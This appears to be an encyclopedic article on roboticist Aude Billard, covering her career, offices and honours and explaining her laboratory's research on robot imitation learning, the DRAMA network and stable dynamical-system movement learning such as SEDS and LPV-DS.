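# Aude Billard: career, research and views on robot learning

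## Career and posts, from physics at EPFL to heading a robot learning laboratory

Aude Billard (born 1971) is a Swiss and French roboticist who studies how robots can learn movements from people. She is a full professor at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), where she founded and heads the Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory (LASA). She trained as a physicist, earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh and worked at the University of Southern California before returning to Lausanne in the early 2000s. In 2024 and 2025 she was president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (IEEE RAS), the field's international professional body. She has also sat in the parliament of the canton of Vaud since 2022.

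Two ideas recur in Billard's research. The first is that a robot can learn a skill by imitating a teacher. The second is that engineers can describe a movement as a function that assigns a velocity to every position, so that the robot always has a next move, even after someone pushes it off course.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A traditional industrial robot repeats a list of positions that an engineer wrote for it. This works on a production line where every part arrives in the same place at the same moment. It fails if a part slips a few centimetres or a person reaches across the line, because the list doesn't account for either. To handle such changes, a robot needs a rule that links what it senses to what it does next, which roboticists call a policy. A policy is a function, a = π(s), that takes the current state s (such as the joint angles and the position of a cup) and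 returns an action a (such as a speed for each joint). The robot often applies this rule hundreds of times a second, so if the cup moves, s changes and the next action changes with it.

Engineers can write a policy by hand for simple tasks, but this is hard to do for grasping. Swissinfo's *Swiss robotics moves from research to delivering products* gives the example of picking up a carton of milk without crushing or dropping it. Nearly everyone can do this, though hardly anyone could write down the forces needed. Soft robotic fingers suit the job better than metal ones, but Billard told the outlet that with soft materials the problem becomes "very non-linear" and the measurements uncertain. This means that squeezing twice as hard does not give twice the grip, and the robot cannot be sure how hard it is squeezing.

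In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, a person performs the task or guides the robot's arm through it by hand, usually several times. The robot records the state and the action at each moment, and a learning algorithm fits a policy to the recorded pairs. In the simplest version, the algorithm picks the function π that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between π(s) and the teacher's action over all the recorded states s. The policy is less reliable in states that nobody demonstrated. A small error carries the arm slightly off the demonstrated path, where the fit is poorer, so the next error tends to be larger. Much of LASA's later work deals with this problem.

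Reinforcement learning works without a teacher. The designer defines a numerical reward, the robot tries actions, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards those that collect the most reward over time. The method can find solutions that no teacher would have thought of, but it usually needs many attempts. These are slow on a physical arm and wear out the hardware, so researchers run most of them in simulation. The designer also has to specify the reward correctly. If it measures only how high the carton rises, a robot that crushes the carton while lifting it still earns the full reward. Many groups start from demonstrations and refine the result by trial and error.

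There is also a commercial reason to teach robots by example. Baptiste Busch, who founded the company AICA with Billard, told Swissinfo that for the buyer of a robot "programming is at least as expensive as the machine itself". Busch has an interest in the comparison because he sells an alternative to conventional programming, but the reasoning holds for a small firm that changes its products often. Such a firm has to pay a programmer again for every new task, whereas a worker who already knows the task could show the robot how to do it.

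### Physics, Edinburgh and Los Angeles

Billard studied physics at EPFL, did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and finished her master's degree in 1995. She then moved to Edinburgh, where she completed a second master's degree in 1996, in knowledge-based systems (programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules). She stayed for a PhD in artificial intelligence, with a thesis on a neural network that let robots learn by imitating a teacher.

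EPFL's *Aude Billard*, her profile and CV, and AMLD's *Aude Billard*, a short biography from a machine learning conference, both date her doctorate to 1998. The title page of the thesis also gives 1998, but the declaration inside is dated March 1999. She probably earned the degree in 1998, and the surviving text of the thesis probably dates from a few months later.

Billard then did a short postdoc, split between EPFL and IDSIA, a Swiss research institute for artificial intelligence. In 1999 she joined the computer science department of the University of Southern California in Los Angeles as a research associate. She became a research assistant professor there the next year and held that post until 2002, working on models of how people and animals imitate. She kept an adjunct professorship at the university after returning to Switzerland.

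### Return to Lausanne

On her return, she received a career award from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research. Its French title, *professeur boursier*, means roughly "professor on a grant". The award lets a young researcher set up a group at a Swiss university with the rank of assistant professor. AMLD dates it to 2002, while EPFL dates it to 2003. The earlier year fits better with an assistant professorship that began in 2002. It would explain the difference if the award was decided in 2002 and funded from 2003.

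A larger conflict concerns when she started at EPFL. NCCR Robotics' *Aude Billard*, a biography from the Swiss national research programme in robotics, dates her move there, as an associate professor, to 2006. That cannot be her starting date, because EPFL lists her as teaching applied machine learning there from 2004. Two of her doctoral students also finished their EPFL theses in 2007, which would have been remarkably quick under a professor who arrived the year before. More likely, she became an assistant professor in 2002 and a tenured associate professor in 2005, with LASA opening in 2006. The programme's biography seems to give the date of a later stage as the date she started.

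Sources give different years for Billard's last promotion, to Full Professor of Microtechnology in EPFL's School of Engineering. NCCR Robotics gives 2014 and other biographies give 2013, while EPFL's *Professor Aude Billard was appointed Full Professor* gives no year.

EPFL lists 34 people who have completed doctorates at LASA under Billard and seven who are working on theirs. She also presided over the EPFL Assembly in 2006 and 2007 and the Teachers' Council from 2013 to 2017, and she was associate dean for education in the School of Engineering in 2024 and 2025.

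### What her honours reward

Three of her distinctions come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional association to which IEEE RAS belongs. In 2015, Billard and two of her doctoral students won the King-Sun Fu Memorial Award, given for the best paper of the year in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, for work on robots that catch objects in flight. She has been an IEEE Fellow since 2020. This is the association's highest grade of membership and recognises a whole career. The IEEE may confer it on no more than one in a thousand of its voting members in any year. In 2022 she received the IEEE RAS Distinguished Service Award, which recognises work for the society. She had sat on its administrative committee from 2006 to 2011 and was its vice-president for publications from 2020 to 2022.

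In 2017, the European Research Council awarded Billard an Advanced Grant, which funds established researchers. Citation counts are a rougher measure of her standing. EPFL reports an h-index of 86 on Google Scholar, meaning that 86 of her publications have at least 86 citations each. Her h-index is 64 on Scopus, which covers fewer kinds of document.

Biographies of Billard differ on the years of several smaller awards. EPFL dates a teaching grant from the chip maker Intel to 1996, while others date it to 2001. The later date is more plausible, since Billard was a master's student in Edinburgh in 1996 and held a faculty post in the United States, where Intel made the grant, in 2001. There is less evidence for choosing between the dates given for her prize as a reviewer for IEEE RAS (2003 or 2013), the Swiss Junior Chamber of Commerce's award for an outstanding young person in science (2001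 or 2003) and her election to the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (2013 or 2016).

### Posts and offices in late 2026

Billard still runs LASA and is academic director of EPFL's Robotics Center, according to *Reimagining robotics for sustainability*, an article by an EPFL writer that Robohub published in September 2026.

Billard was president of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society (RAS) from 2024 to 2025, according to the CV on her EPFL profile, although the introduction on the same page still describes her as president. An earlier EPFL announcement, *Aude Billard is IEEE-RAS president-elect* (2022), gives January 2023 as the start of her presidency, but it also lists her as president-elect for all of 2022 and 2023, which fits a 2024 start. According to EPFL's *Prof. Aude Billard President of IEEE Robotics & Automation Society*, the society has thousands of members, publishes 18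 journals and oversees 78 international conferences. These include ICRA and IROS, the two largest in robotics.

Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, chose Billard to lead its "Innovation Booster" for robotics, a network set up to bring researchers and companies together early in a project. Swissinfo reported a budget of 500,000 Swiss francs a year, and Billard said the network would support at least ten projects annually. One project was a self-driving shopping trolley for blind and visually impaired people, built at a university of applied sciences in eastern Switzerland. By January 2026 its prototype was on trial in a supermarket. That month, Innosuisse announced in *End of mandate for five Innovation Boosters* (2026) that the robotics programme had finished after running from 2021 to 2025. The network has formed an association to continue supporting its community. Billard directed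 the programme from 2022 to 2025, according to her CV.

Billard appears to still hold two other roles. An EPFL page lists her as director of the robot learning programme of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, since 2020, and as a director of the Robot Learning Foundation since 2022. The page may be out of date on these roles, since its introduction is out of date on the IEEE RAS presidency.

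She is also a founder of three companies, DIDEL, Pomelo and the more recent AICA. In EPFL's *Activités extérieures 2012* (2014), a register of professors' outside interests, Billard declared that she held shares in DIDEL and sat on Pomelo's board. Her current CV lists her as "Founder & Associate" of all three companies, and an associate in a Swiss company is normally a part-owner.

AICA, founded in 2019, is the company most closely tied to her research. Manufacturers had been asking LASA to put its methods on their machines, but a university laboratory is not set up to do that, Busch told Swissinfo. AICA started as a consultancy and soon switched to selling software to integrators, which install robots in other companies' plants. The software's interface lets customers without an engineering degree reprogram a robot or teach it a new task themselves.

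Outside her academic career, Billard is a politician in the Social Democratic Party, and she was already a Lausanne city councillor when Swissinfo profiled her. *Aude Billard, membre du Grand Conseil*, the cantonal parliament's entry on the Canton de Vaud website, records her election in 2022 for the Lausanne-Ville district. Most of what she has raised there is ordinary local politics, such as a question about clearing snow from pavements. A proposal closer to engineering, from February 2023, was that the canton develop ways of storing electrical energy. She was still active in the chamber in 2026, when the Feuille des avis officiels, the canton's official gazette, listed her motion on tax deductions that lose value through inflation.

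## Early research in Edinburgh and California on robots that learn by imitation

Billard's first robots learned words. A computer can use the word "north" correctly in thousands of sentences without linking it to any direction. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If a program defines each symbol only through other symbols, none of them acquires a meaning. Grounding a word means tying it to what the agent itself perceives and does. For a robot with a compass, "north" could stand for a particular compass reading.

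Another problem in learning words from a teacher is that the robot's sensors detect many things at once when it receives a word, and most of them have nothing to do with that word. Parents and children solve this by pointing and by following each other's gaze. In her doctoral thesis, *DRAMA, a connectionist model for robot learning* (1998), Billard proposed that a robot could use imitation instead. A learner that copies its teacher's movements goes where the teacher goes and faces the same way, so the two have similar perceptions when the teacher names something. The learner then has to work out which perceptions regularly accompany each word.

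Gillian Hayes and Kerstin Dautenhahn supervised the thesis. The examiners were David Willshaw, whose model of memory Billard had extended, and Rolf Pfeifer, who held that a robot's concepts must develop from its sensing and moving.

Billard's work on robots that learn by imitation goes back to her master's project in Edinburgh, *Allo Kazam, do You Follow Me?* (1996). She built two mobile robots, a teacher and a student. The student learned words for moving and being stopped, for objects such as a battery, and for distance, without the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Billard wrote that success "depended upon the right circumstances".

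Results in the doctoral thesis show how narrow those circumstances were. In an early experiment, a LEGO robot followed its teacher and learned words for going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It learned all four in 60% of the trials, and even then it had linked "left" and "right" to the wrong movement almost as often as to the correct one. This happened because the student was still driving straight ahead behind the teacher when the teacher turned and sent the word. The same problem occurred at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Billard spent a month in Luc Steels's laboratory. On a small hill there, the teacher sent the word for climbing while the student was still on flat ground. Her early network could only link things that happened at the same instant, so it needed a memory of recent events and a way to ignore readings that had not changed.

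### How DRAMA stores an association

The improved network was the Dynamical Recurrent Associative Memory Architecture, or DRAMA. *DRAMA, a Connectionist Architecture for Control and Learning in Autonomous Robots* (Billard and Hayes, 1999) starts from an associative memory that Willshaw and colleagues published in 1969. Its connections form a grid, with input units as rows and output units as columns, and each unit is either on (1) or off (0). When an input and an output are on together, the connection between them changes from 0 to 1 and stays there. This is a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between two units when they are active together. To recall a pattern, the network switches on the inputs and counts how many of them have a connection of 1 to each output. An output comes on if its count is at least the number of active inputs. This memory is sensitive to noise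 because one accidental coincidence changes a connection as much as a hundred real ones.

DRAMA stores two numbers on each connection instead of a single mark, and it processes the sensor readings before they reach the network. Each sensor turns its reading into a string of bits. In the paper's example, the compass has eight bits, one for each 45-degree sector, and only one is on at a time. An event detector compares each string with the previous one and passes it on only if it has changed enough. While a robot drives steadily north, its compass therefore sends nothing new to the network.

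When a unit receives an event, its activity jumps to 1 and then fades, because each processing step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, the activity after three steps is 0.9³, or 0.729. This fading trace is the robot's short-term memory. The remaining activity also indicates how long ago the event took place.

Learning happens when one unit switches on while another is still fading. The network then updates two numbers on the connection from the earlier unit to the later one:

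- The confidence factor records how often the two units have fired together. It rises by a fixed amount each time.
- The time parameter records the usual delay between them. It is the average activity left in the earlier unit when the later one switches on. If the pair has occurred n times before and the earlier unit's activity is now y, the new value is (n × old value + y) / (n + 1). A value near 1 means that the second event follows almost at once.

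Retrieval uses both numbers. An active unit can switch on another only when its own activity has faded to roughly the stored time parameter, which means the usual delay has passed. The connection's confidence factor must also reach a set fraction, 1/T, of the largest confidence factor among the competing connections. Billard and Hayes call this a winner-take-all mechanism, although several units can win if their values are close.

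In an example with invented numbers, a teacher robot sends the radio word "north" 20 times, each time as it turns north. The learner, following behind, turns to the north sector three steps later on 14 of these occasions, but ends up in the next sector to the east on four and the next sector to the west on two. If each pairing adds 1, the connections from the word to these three compass bits have confidence factors of 14, 4 and 2. The time parameter for north is 0.729. With T set to 2, a connection needs a confidence factor of at least 7 to turn on its bit. When the robot next receives the word, only the north bit comes on, about three steps later. The six wrong pairings remain in the network but have no effect. If the word had been paired with the eastern sector seven times, that bit would have come on too.

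The robots' hardware explains much of this design. They ran on a 30 MHz processor that had 128 kilobytes of working memory and could calculate only with whole numbers. Backpropagation, the usual method for training networks with feedback connections, requires derivatives and, by Billard's estimate, 100 to 1,000 computing steps for each new set of readings. DRAMA updates its connections in a single step, so a robot could learn while driving. In Billard and Hayes's simulations of a 20-unit network, recall stayed perfect with up to 30% noise.

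However, DRAMA uses its units inefficiently. It works best when patterns have no units in common, so each reading the robot must distinguish needs its own unit. A network of N units can store at most N pairs of patterns if it ignores timing, or N(N − 1) if different delays help to separate them. With 20 units, the limits are 20 and 380 pairs.

### Testing whether imitation helps

For the main experiment, Billard put two LEGO robots in a 2.5 by 2 metre cage that powered them through its roof and floor, like bumper cars. The learner drove towards a lamp on the teacher, and the teacher waited if it lost sight of the learner. The teacher radioed words for moving, stopping, turning left, turning right and the four compass directions, but about a fifth of the signals never arrived.

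Billard ran five trials of about an hour and a half each. In the first half of each trial, the teacher taught six words, and the learner acquired an average of 96% of them, compared with 80% in 100 simulated runs. She attributed most of the difference to lining up the physical robots by hand at the start, so the higher figure does not mean that real robots learn better than simulated ones. The learner now acquired the words for left and right turns, which had been very difficult for the earlier network, in every trial.

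The short-term memory had to last the right amount of time. In a simulation with five objects at least 5.5 robot lengths apart, the learner acquired all five names when its memory covered 4.5 robot lengths of travel. When its memory covered only 2.5 lengths, it often forgot a word before reaching the object, and when it covered 33, it linked words to too many objects.

Billard then simulated nine robots among nine coloured patches. One robot knew the names of the patches, and each of the other eight could start teaching once it had recorded a pairing of word and colour a set number of times. When that number was 10, 20 or 30, learners started teaching too early and their mistakes spread until they outnumbered the correct associations. When it was 50, the group learned the vocabulary. Billard and Dautenhahn (1999), in *Experiments in Learning by Imitation*, found that robots with a shared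 vocabulary learned the locations of patches faster when they could radio them to each other.

To isolate the effect of imitation, Billard compared two simulated learners that shared a teacher. One followed other robots, while the other avoided them as obstacles. Over ten runs, the follower learned on average 60% of the words for its own compass orientation. The other learned none of these, though it did learn some of the words for patches and positions, more slowly. Two robots near the same patch can both detect it whichever way they are facing, but they will rarely have the same heading unless one follows the other.

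Billard and Dautenhahn concluded that imitation is necessary for grounding words about a robot's internal perceptions, such as its orientation, and that it speeds up the learning of words about the outside world. The claim that imitation is necessary is too strong, because in another experiment in Billard's thesis, a person taught a robot the four compass words without the robot following anyone. The robot learned all four after one lap of four corridors at right angles to each other, whose walls kept it pointing in the right direction. The comparison between the two learners was also uneven, because the one that did not follow steered away from its teacher.

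The experiments better support a weaker claim, that a learner needs to share its teacher's perceptions and that following the teacher is an easy way to do so. Following is also a very simple kind of imitation. Billard programmed it in advance, and many researchers on animal behaviour reserve the word "imitation" for copying something new.

### Robota, the doll robot

Robota had the head, arms and legs of a commercial doll on a body of LEGO bricks. Billard built it with Auke Jan Ijspeert, a fellow doctoral student. The demonstrator held infrared emitters and wore glasses with infrared receivers, which let the doll detect arm and head movements and mirror them. It used simple if-then rules for mirroring and DRAMA for learning. The doll also had a keyboard with eight keys, each standing for a word or a dance, and a pocket recorder that played back spoken words.

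To teach a dance, the demonstrator performed a sequence of arm and head movements, which the doll mirrored, and then pressed a key. After one to three demonstrations, pressing the key made the doll repeat the sequence with the original pauses. Teaching eight dances took 10 to 15 minutes. This was learning from demonstration on a small scale, since the doll could already lift and lower its arms and turn its head and learned only the order and timing of these movements.

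Five people also taught Robota to describe what was happening to it, using sequences of keys such as "I move right arm" and "You touch left arm". When a demonstrator triggered both events at once, the doll lit only the key for "arm", the one word the two sentences had in common. Billard took this as evidence that the robot could learn the meanings of single words from whole sentences. However, she had given the network separate units for arm, foot, left and right, so the robot had to learn which key went with each category but not the categories themselves. She acknowledged that the result depended on this encoding.

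Billard also tried the doll with nine five-year-olds, six boys and three girls, for about 20 minutes each. She presented it as a baby that could not speak yet. When it cried, the child fed it with a bottle and then pressed the key for "food". The doll later said "food" when it cried again. Eight of the children said they liked the game. The ninth found the doll's words hard to understand and its switches hard to press. None had time to teach the whole vocabulary, and Billard could not tell whether all of them understood that the doll was learning from them. She did not intend the sessions as a psychological study. They are reasonable evidence that young children enjoy a doll that responds to them, but much weaker evidence that children can teach a robot.

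Billard acknowledged several limits of DRAMA. Someone had to set the length of the short-term memory by hand, because her method for adjusting it automatically would have needed about 40 minutes of teaching for a single dance. Using a camera would have required a unit for each pixel or group of pixels, so another network would first have had to simplify the image. DRAMA also lacked hidden units, the intermediate units that allow a network to learn structure such as symmetry on its own. It learned only regular patterns in language, and Billard did not know whether it could handle exceptions to grammatical rules or the nested structures of natural sentences.

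### A model of imitation based on brain regions

In Edinburgh, Billard had used imitation mostly to teach robots words. At the University of Southern California, she studied how a robot could learn new movements by watching them performed. Her collaborators there included Maja Matarić, who had commented on drafts of her Edinburgh work, and Stefan Schaal, who had used human demonstrations to teach a robot to juggle.

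Billard (2001), in *Learning Motor Skills by Imitation*, started from mirror neurons. These are cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform a similar action. They suggested how a brain might turn the sight of a movement into the command to make it. Billard's model has seven modules. Five are named after parts of the nervous system (the temporal cortex, primary motor cortex, premotor cortex, cerebellum and spinal cord), and the other two handle attention and decisions.

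The temporal cortex module receives the positions of the demonstrator's joints. It calculates the direction in which each part of a limb moves relative to the part above it, so a hand that moves only because the elbow bends counts as still. The primary motor cortex module maps each direction to the muscles that would produce it. An attention module passes this information on for learning only when a limb has noticeably changed position, much as DRAMA's event detectors do. The premotor module then uses DRAMA to learn which movements go together, and the cerebellum module uses it to learn their timing and extent. Units in the premotor module respond both to an observed movement and to the command for the same movement, which makes them an abstract version of mirror neurons.

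Billard tested the model on two simulated humanoids, one demonstrating and the other imitating, with 65 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of joint movement. The tasks were repetitive arm and leg movements, swinging movements of the shoulders and elbows, and reaching and grasping. The swinging movements came from video of a person, using a system that could track only the upper body in two dimensions.

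With Matarić, Billard also compared the model's arm movements with human ones. A close match would show that modules connected in this way are enough to produce humanlike movement, but not that the brain works the same way, because very different control systems can move an arm along the same path. Billard described only the spinal cord module, which she borrowed from Ijspeert's models of vertebrates, as biologically plausible in structure. DRAMA's learning rules are not biological, and a set of if-then rules decides when the model stops watching and starts moving.

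Her biological claim was therefore about how brain regions divide the work, and there was still little evidence for it. At the time, mirror neurons had been observed only in monkeys, and only for reaching and grasping, and most researchers thought monkeys were incapable of true imitation. A stronger test would be to disable one module and see whether the model makes the same errors as a person with damage to the corresponding brain region.

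These objections matter less for robotics, since a useful controller does not have to resemble a brain. Billard planned to work with Schaal and his collaborators to run the model on a hydraulic humanoid at the ATR research institute in Kyoto. A physical robot would, however, expose a practical weakness in DRAMA, which stores a sequence as events separated by learned delays. Storing a sequence this way does not in itself let an arm recover if someone pushes it off course. Billard later approached this problem with dynamical systems.

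## The laboratory's main work: learning stable movements from demonstrations

A robot that plays back a recorded movement, as Robota did with its dances, follows a clock. Suppose a person holds the arm still for two seconds. The clock keeps running, so when the person lets go, the arm cuts across to the position two seconds further on in the recording. If someone moves the cup the arm is reaching for, the arm still goes to where the cup was. Engineers can write rules for re-timing the recording, but Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011) argued in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models* that good rules are hard to find and differ from task to task.

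A dynamical system, v = f(x), calculates the velocity v from the position x alone, without reference to time, so after an interruption or a push the robot continues from its current position. LASA measures positions relative to the target, so moving the cup ten centimetres to the left has the same effect on the calculation as pushing the hand ten centimetres to the right.

A path therefore cannot cross itself, because the robot would need two different velocities at the crossing. To teach the humanoid robot iCub to move its hand in a loop that crosses itself, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard added the hand's current velocity to x. This distinguishes the first pass through the crossing from the second but doubles the number of dimensions to learn.

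### First attempts by Hersch and Calinon

Two of Billard's early doctoral students each solved part of the problem. Micha Hersch, who finished his doctorate in 2009, built a controller from two dynamical systems, one for the position of the hand and one for the joint angles. It adapted when someone moved the target, but it relied on an internal clock. Sylvain Calinon, who finished in 2007, worked on learning gestures with probabilistic models. These models record both the average of several demonstrations and how much they vary, which helps separate the essential parts of a movement from the accidental ones. A method he published with Billard and others in 2010 needed no clock, but it could not guarantee that the arm would reach its target.

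Calinon's model blended several simple linear systems, and the group checked only that each was stable on its own. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard showed with two matrices why this is not enough:

A = [[−1, −10], [1, −1]] and B = [[−1, 1], [−10, −1]]

Either matrix alone makes every movement spiral in to the target at (0, 0). But if the two are mixed equally, the velocity at (1, −1) is (3.5, −3.5), which points directly away from the target.

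### How SEDS guarantees that the arm arrives

Mohammad Khansari-Zadeh, an aerospace engineer who finished his doctorate at LASA in 2012, worked out with Billard a condition that rules such mixtures out. Their method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), computes the velocity as

v = Σₖ hₖ(x) Aₖ (x − x*)

Here x* is the target, and each matrix Aₖ turns the displacement from the target into a velocity. Each matrix describes the movement in one region of space, and the weight hₖ(x) sets how much that matrix counts at x. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. To find them, SEDS fits a few bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters to the recorded positions and velocities. The weight hₖ(x) is the probability that a point at x belongs to cluster k.

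The condition is that every Aₖ + Aₖᵀ is negative definite, where Aₖᵀ is Aₖ with its rows and columns swapped. This means that zᵀ(Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)z is below zero for every nonzero vector z. An optimizer searches for the clusters that make the demonstrations most probable while meeting this condition. It can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so Khansari-Zadeh and Billard ran it three or four times and kept the best result.

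The proof of stability is short. Let z = x − x* be the displacement from the target, and let V = ½ zᵀz be half the squared distance. While the target stays still, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = zᵀv = Σₖ hₖ(x) zᵀAₖz = ½ Σₖ hₖ(x) zᵀ(Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)z

No term in the last sum is positive, and at least one is negative because the weights sum to 1, so V falls everywhere except at the target. Engineers call a quantity like this a Lyapunov function. It behaves like the height of a marble rolling down a bowl that has no dents to trap it.

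For an example in two dimensions, put the target at (0, 0), give two matrices equal weights, and let

A₁ = [[−1, 2], [−2, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [0, −3]]

Both matrices meet the condition, since A₁ + A₁ᵀ has −2 and −2 on its diagonal, A₂ + A₂ᵀ has −2 and −6, and all other entries are zero. The average of the two matrices is [[−1, 1], [−1, −2]], so at (2, 1) the velocity is (−1, −4) and V changes at the rate 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−4) = −6. If someone then pushes the hand to (3, −1), V doubles from 2.5 to 5, but the velocity there is (−4, −1) and V changes at the rate −11. The robot does not have to plan a new path. With these two matrices, the distance to the target at least halves every 0.7 seconds for any weights, provided nobody pushes the hand again.

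Khansari-Zadeh and Billard tested SEDS on 20 handwriting motions and on two robots. After six demonstrations, an industrial arm could put small blocks into a container, and it changed course at once when the researchers moved the container 1.5 seconds into the movement. When the arm started from the left of the container, where nobody had given a demonstration, it went round to the right and approached from there. It still reached the container, as the theorem guarantees, but needed more demonstrations to take a sensible route.

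SEDS was about as accurate on the handwriting as two standard regression methods that do not guarantee stability. Gaussian process regression, which also lacks that guarantee, was more accurate than all three, but it produced false targets away from the demonstrations, where the arm would stop.

### Movements that must first go away from the target

The proof requires the distance to the target to fall throughout the movement, so the robot cannot learn a movement that begins by increasing it, such as backing a hand out of a shelf before lowering it to a table. *Incremental Skill Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems* (2020) names the conflict between such demonstrations and the stability constraint as the main limitation of SEDS. The letters "S" and "W" show the problem on a small scale, because the pen moves away from its end point partway through each. SEDS reproduces both imperfectly, according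 to *Learning from Demonstration with Implicit Nonlinear Dynamics Models* (2024). Khansari-Zadeh and Billard had warned that their conditions might be too strict for some complex motions.

They responded in 2014 with *Learning control Lyapunov function to ensure stability*. This method learns a more flexible V from the demonstrations instead of fixing it as half the squared distance. During the movement, it corrects the velocity whenever V would otherwise not decrease.

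Nadia Figueroa, who finished her doctorate in 2019, developed the most widely used successor with Billard. Their *A Physically-Consistent Bayesian Non-Parametric Mixture Model for Dynamical System Learning* (2018) keeps the mixture of linear systems but measures progress with V = zᵀPz and also learns the matrix P. The condition becomes that AₖᵀP + PAₖ is negative definite for every k. Points with equal V now lie on an ellipse around the target instead of a circle, so the hand can move away from the target in one direction while making progress in another. For example, if V = z₁² + 9z₂², moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) increases the hand's distance from the target from 1.41 to 2.06 units but reduces V from 10 to 6.25.

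Researchers call this method LPV-DS, short for linear parameter varying dynamical system. It chooses the number of clusters automatically. Unlike SEDS, it can also update a model incrementally with new batches of demonstrations, and the model remains stable. In 2024, *SE(3) Linear Parameter Varying Dynamical Systems for Globally Asymptotically Stable End-Effector Control* extended the method to the hand's orientation as well as its position, which matters when the hand is holding a full cup, for example.

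Even with an ellipse, LPV-DS cannot learn to back straight out of the shelf if the target is inside it, because moving directly away from the target increases V for any P. Other groups learn a smooth transformation that warps the space so that even a winding path approaches the target steadily.

### Obstacles, joints and inaccurate arms

Stability ensures that a movement ends at its target, but not that it avoids obstacles on the way. In 2011, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard left obstacle avoidance to later work, and they soon developed a method for it. According to the overview *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (2024), the robot multiplies the learned velocity by a matrix that depends on the obstacle, which steers the arm around it in real time without new teaching.

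*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (September 2026) presents a method that runs the learned system forward from the current state to find the smallest safety margin over the whole movement. If the movement would enter the obstacle, a filter changes the velocity so that the arm moves along the boundary of the safe region and still reaches the target. LPV-DS models are stable and approach their target at a known minimum rate, so the method can calculate how far ahead it has to check.

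Joint limits are harder to deal with. SEDS and LPV-DS usually control the position of the hand, and separate software converts this into joint angles. The joints can be unable to reach those angles, or can move quite differently from the way the teacher moved them. Learning the joint angles directly would avoid the conversion, but it would mean learning in seven dimensions for a typical arm instead of three for the hand's position. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, note that the complexity of methods without a clock has limited them to rather few dimensions, while methods driven by time scale well to many joints.

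LPV-DS is difficult to solve because its stability condition multiplies P by the matrices Aₖ, and both are unknown. In *Scalable Learning of High-Dimensional Demonstrations with Composition of Linear Parameter Varying*, Agrawal, Kussaba and colleagues (2025) split the problem into smaller systems, solved each one and then checked that the combination was stable. In two simulated seven-joint examples, standard LPV-DS found no solution, while their method took 101 and 146 seconds on a laptop. A neural network did comparably well on the simpler example, but on the other it took 560 seconds and had a mean squared error of 7.00, compared with 0.37 for the split method. The new method's constraints still concern only stability, so they don't prevent a joint from moving past its limit in regions the teacher never visited.

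The proof also assumes that the arm moves as the system commands. Real arms respond late, carry unexpected loads and have motors that fall short of the requested speed. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier methods for assuming a "perfect executor". Its controller predicts where the hand should be, treats any deviation as a disturbance and adjusts the command to cancel it. It does not need access to the arm's built-in motor controller, which manufacturers often keep closed. Pathak and colleagues tested it on handwriting datasets, including LASA's, under several kinds of disturbance.

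They also wanted the hand to return to the planned path after a push. SEDS instead sends the hand to the target from its new position, which is fine for putting down a cup but not for cleaning a surface, where the hand has to follow the path. Figueroa and Billard had published a method in 2022 that draws the arm back to the path in critical regions, but a person has to mark those regions. Pathak and colleagues instead match the hand's recent movement to the most similar stretch of the path, so that a delayed robot does not skip ahead to make up for lost time.

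### Catching objects in flight

LASA's best-known experiment applied these ideas to a task that left very little time to react. In *Catching Objects in Flight*, Kim, Shukla and Billard (2014) used a seven-joint arm with a four-fingered hand to catch an empty bottle, a partly filled bottle, a tennis racket and a cardboard box. A racket is harder to catch than a ball because the hand has to meet the handle while the racket turns, and the water in the partly filled bottle shifts the bottle's centre of mass during the flight.

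The robot learned each part of the task from examples. It learned to predict each object's position and orientation from about 20 throws of that object. People showed it where to grasp the objects and guided its arm through about 20 reaching movements. During a throw, it kept updating its prediction and chose a point where a graspable part of the object would come within reach, which took about 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary four-core computer. The dynamical system then moved the hand to that point, and a second, coupled system closed the fingers as the hand approached.

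Catching was difficult because the system did not track time, so it would bring the hand to the target eventually but not necessarily at the right moment. Kim and colleagues therefore added a controller that ran the system forward to estimate when the hand would arrive, then adjusted the hand's speed so that it arrived on time.

They threw each object 20 times from about 3.5 metres away. Nine of the 80 throws never came within reach, and the robot caught 52 of the other 71, or 73%. In 12 of the 19 failures, the joints could not move fast enough to reach the required position. In four more, a finger knocked the object away, and in the last three the arm exceeded its torque limits and stopped. The theory leaves out the joint limits that caused most of these failures.

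Ten untrained people standing next to the robot caught the empty bottle in 38 of 100 throws, using only their right hand and without stepping. The best caught 70% and the worst 10%. This is weak evidence that the robot was better than people at catching, because the robot had practised with the objects and tracked them with a motion capture system, and its score left out the throws it could not reach.

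EPFL's *Ultra-fast, the robotic arm can catch objects on the fly* (2014) reported that the robot reacts and grasps objects "in less than five hundredths of a second". That can only be the time the robot takes to start responding, because its fastest joints turn at 180 degrees per second and could move only nine degrees in that time. The announcement also lists a hammer among the objects, but Kim and colleagues ran their hammer experiments in simulation.

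The hand stopped at the catching point, so objects tended to bounce off it. In *A Dynamical System Approach for Catching Softly a Flying Object*, Mirrazavi Salehian, Khoramshahi and Billard (2016) instead had the hand arrive with a chosen velocity, so that it could move along with the object. In tests with three objects, this worked considerably better than stopping.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

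All these methods assume that the teacher can do the task. If every demonstration spills the coffee, a stable system will reliably spill it too. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) argued that a robot can still learn from a person who only fails, using the failed attempts to work out what to avoid and roughly where to look for a solution.

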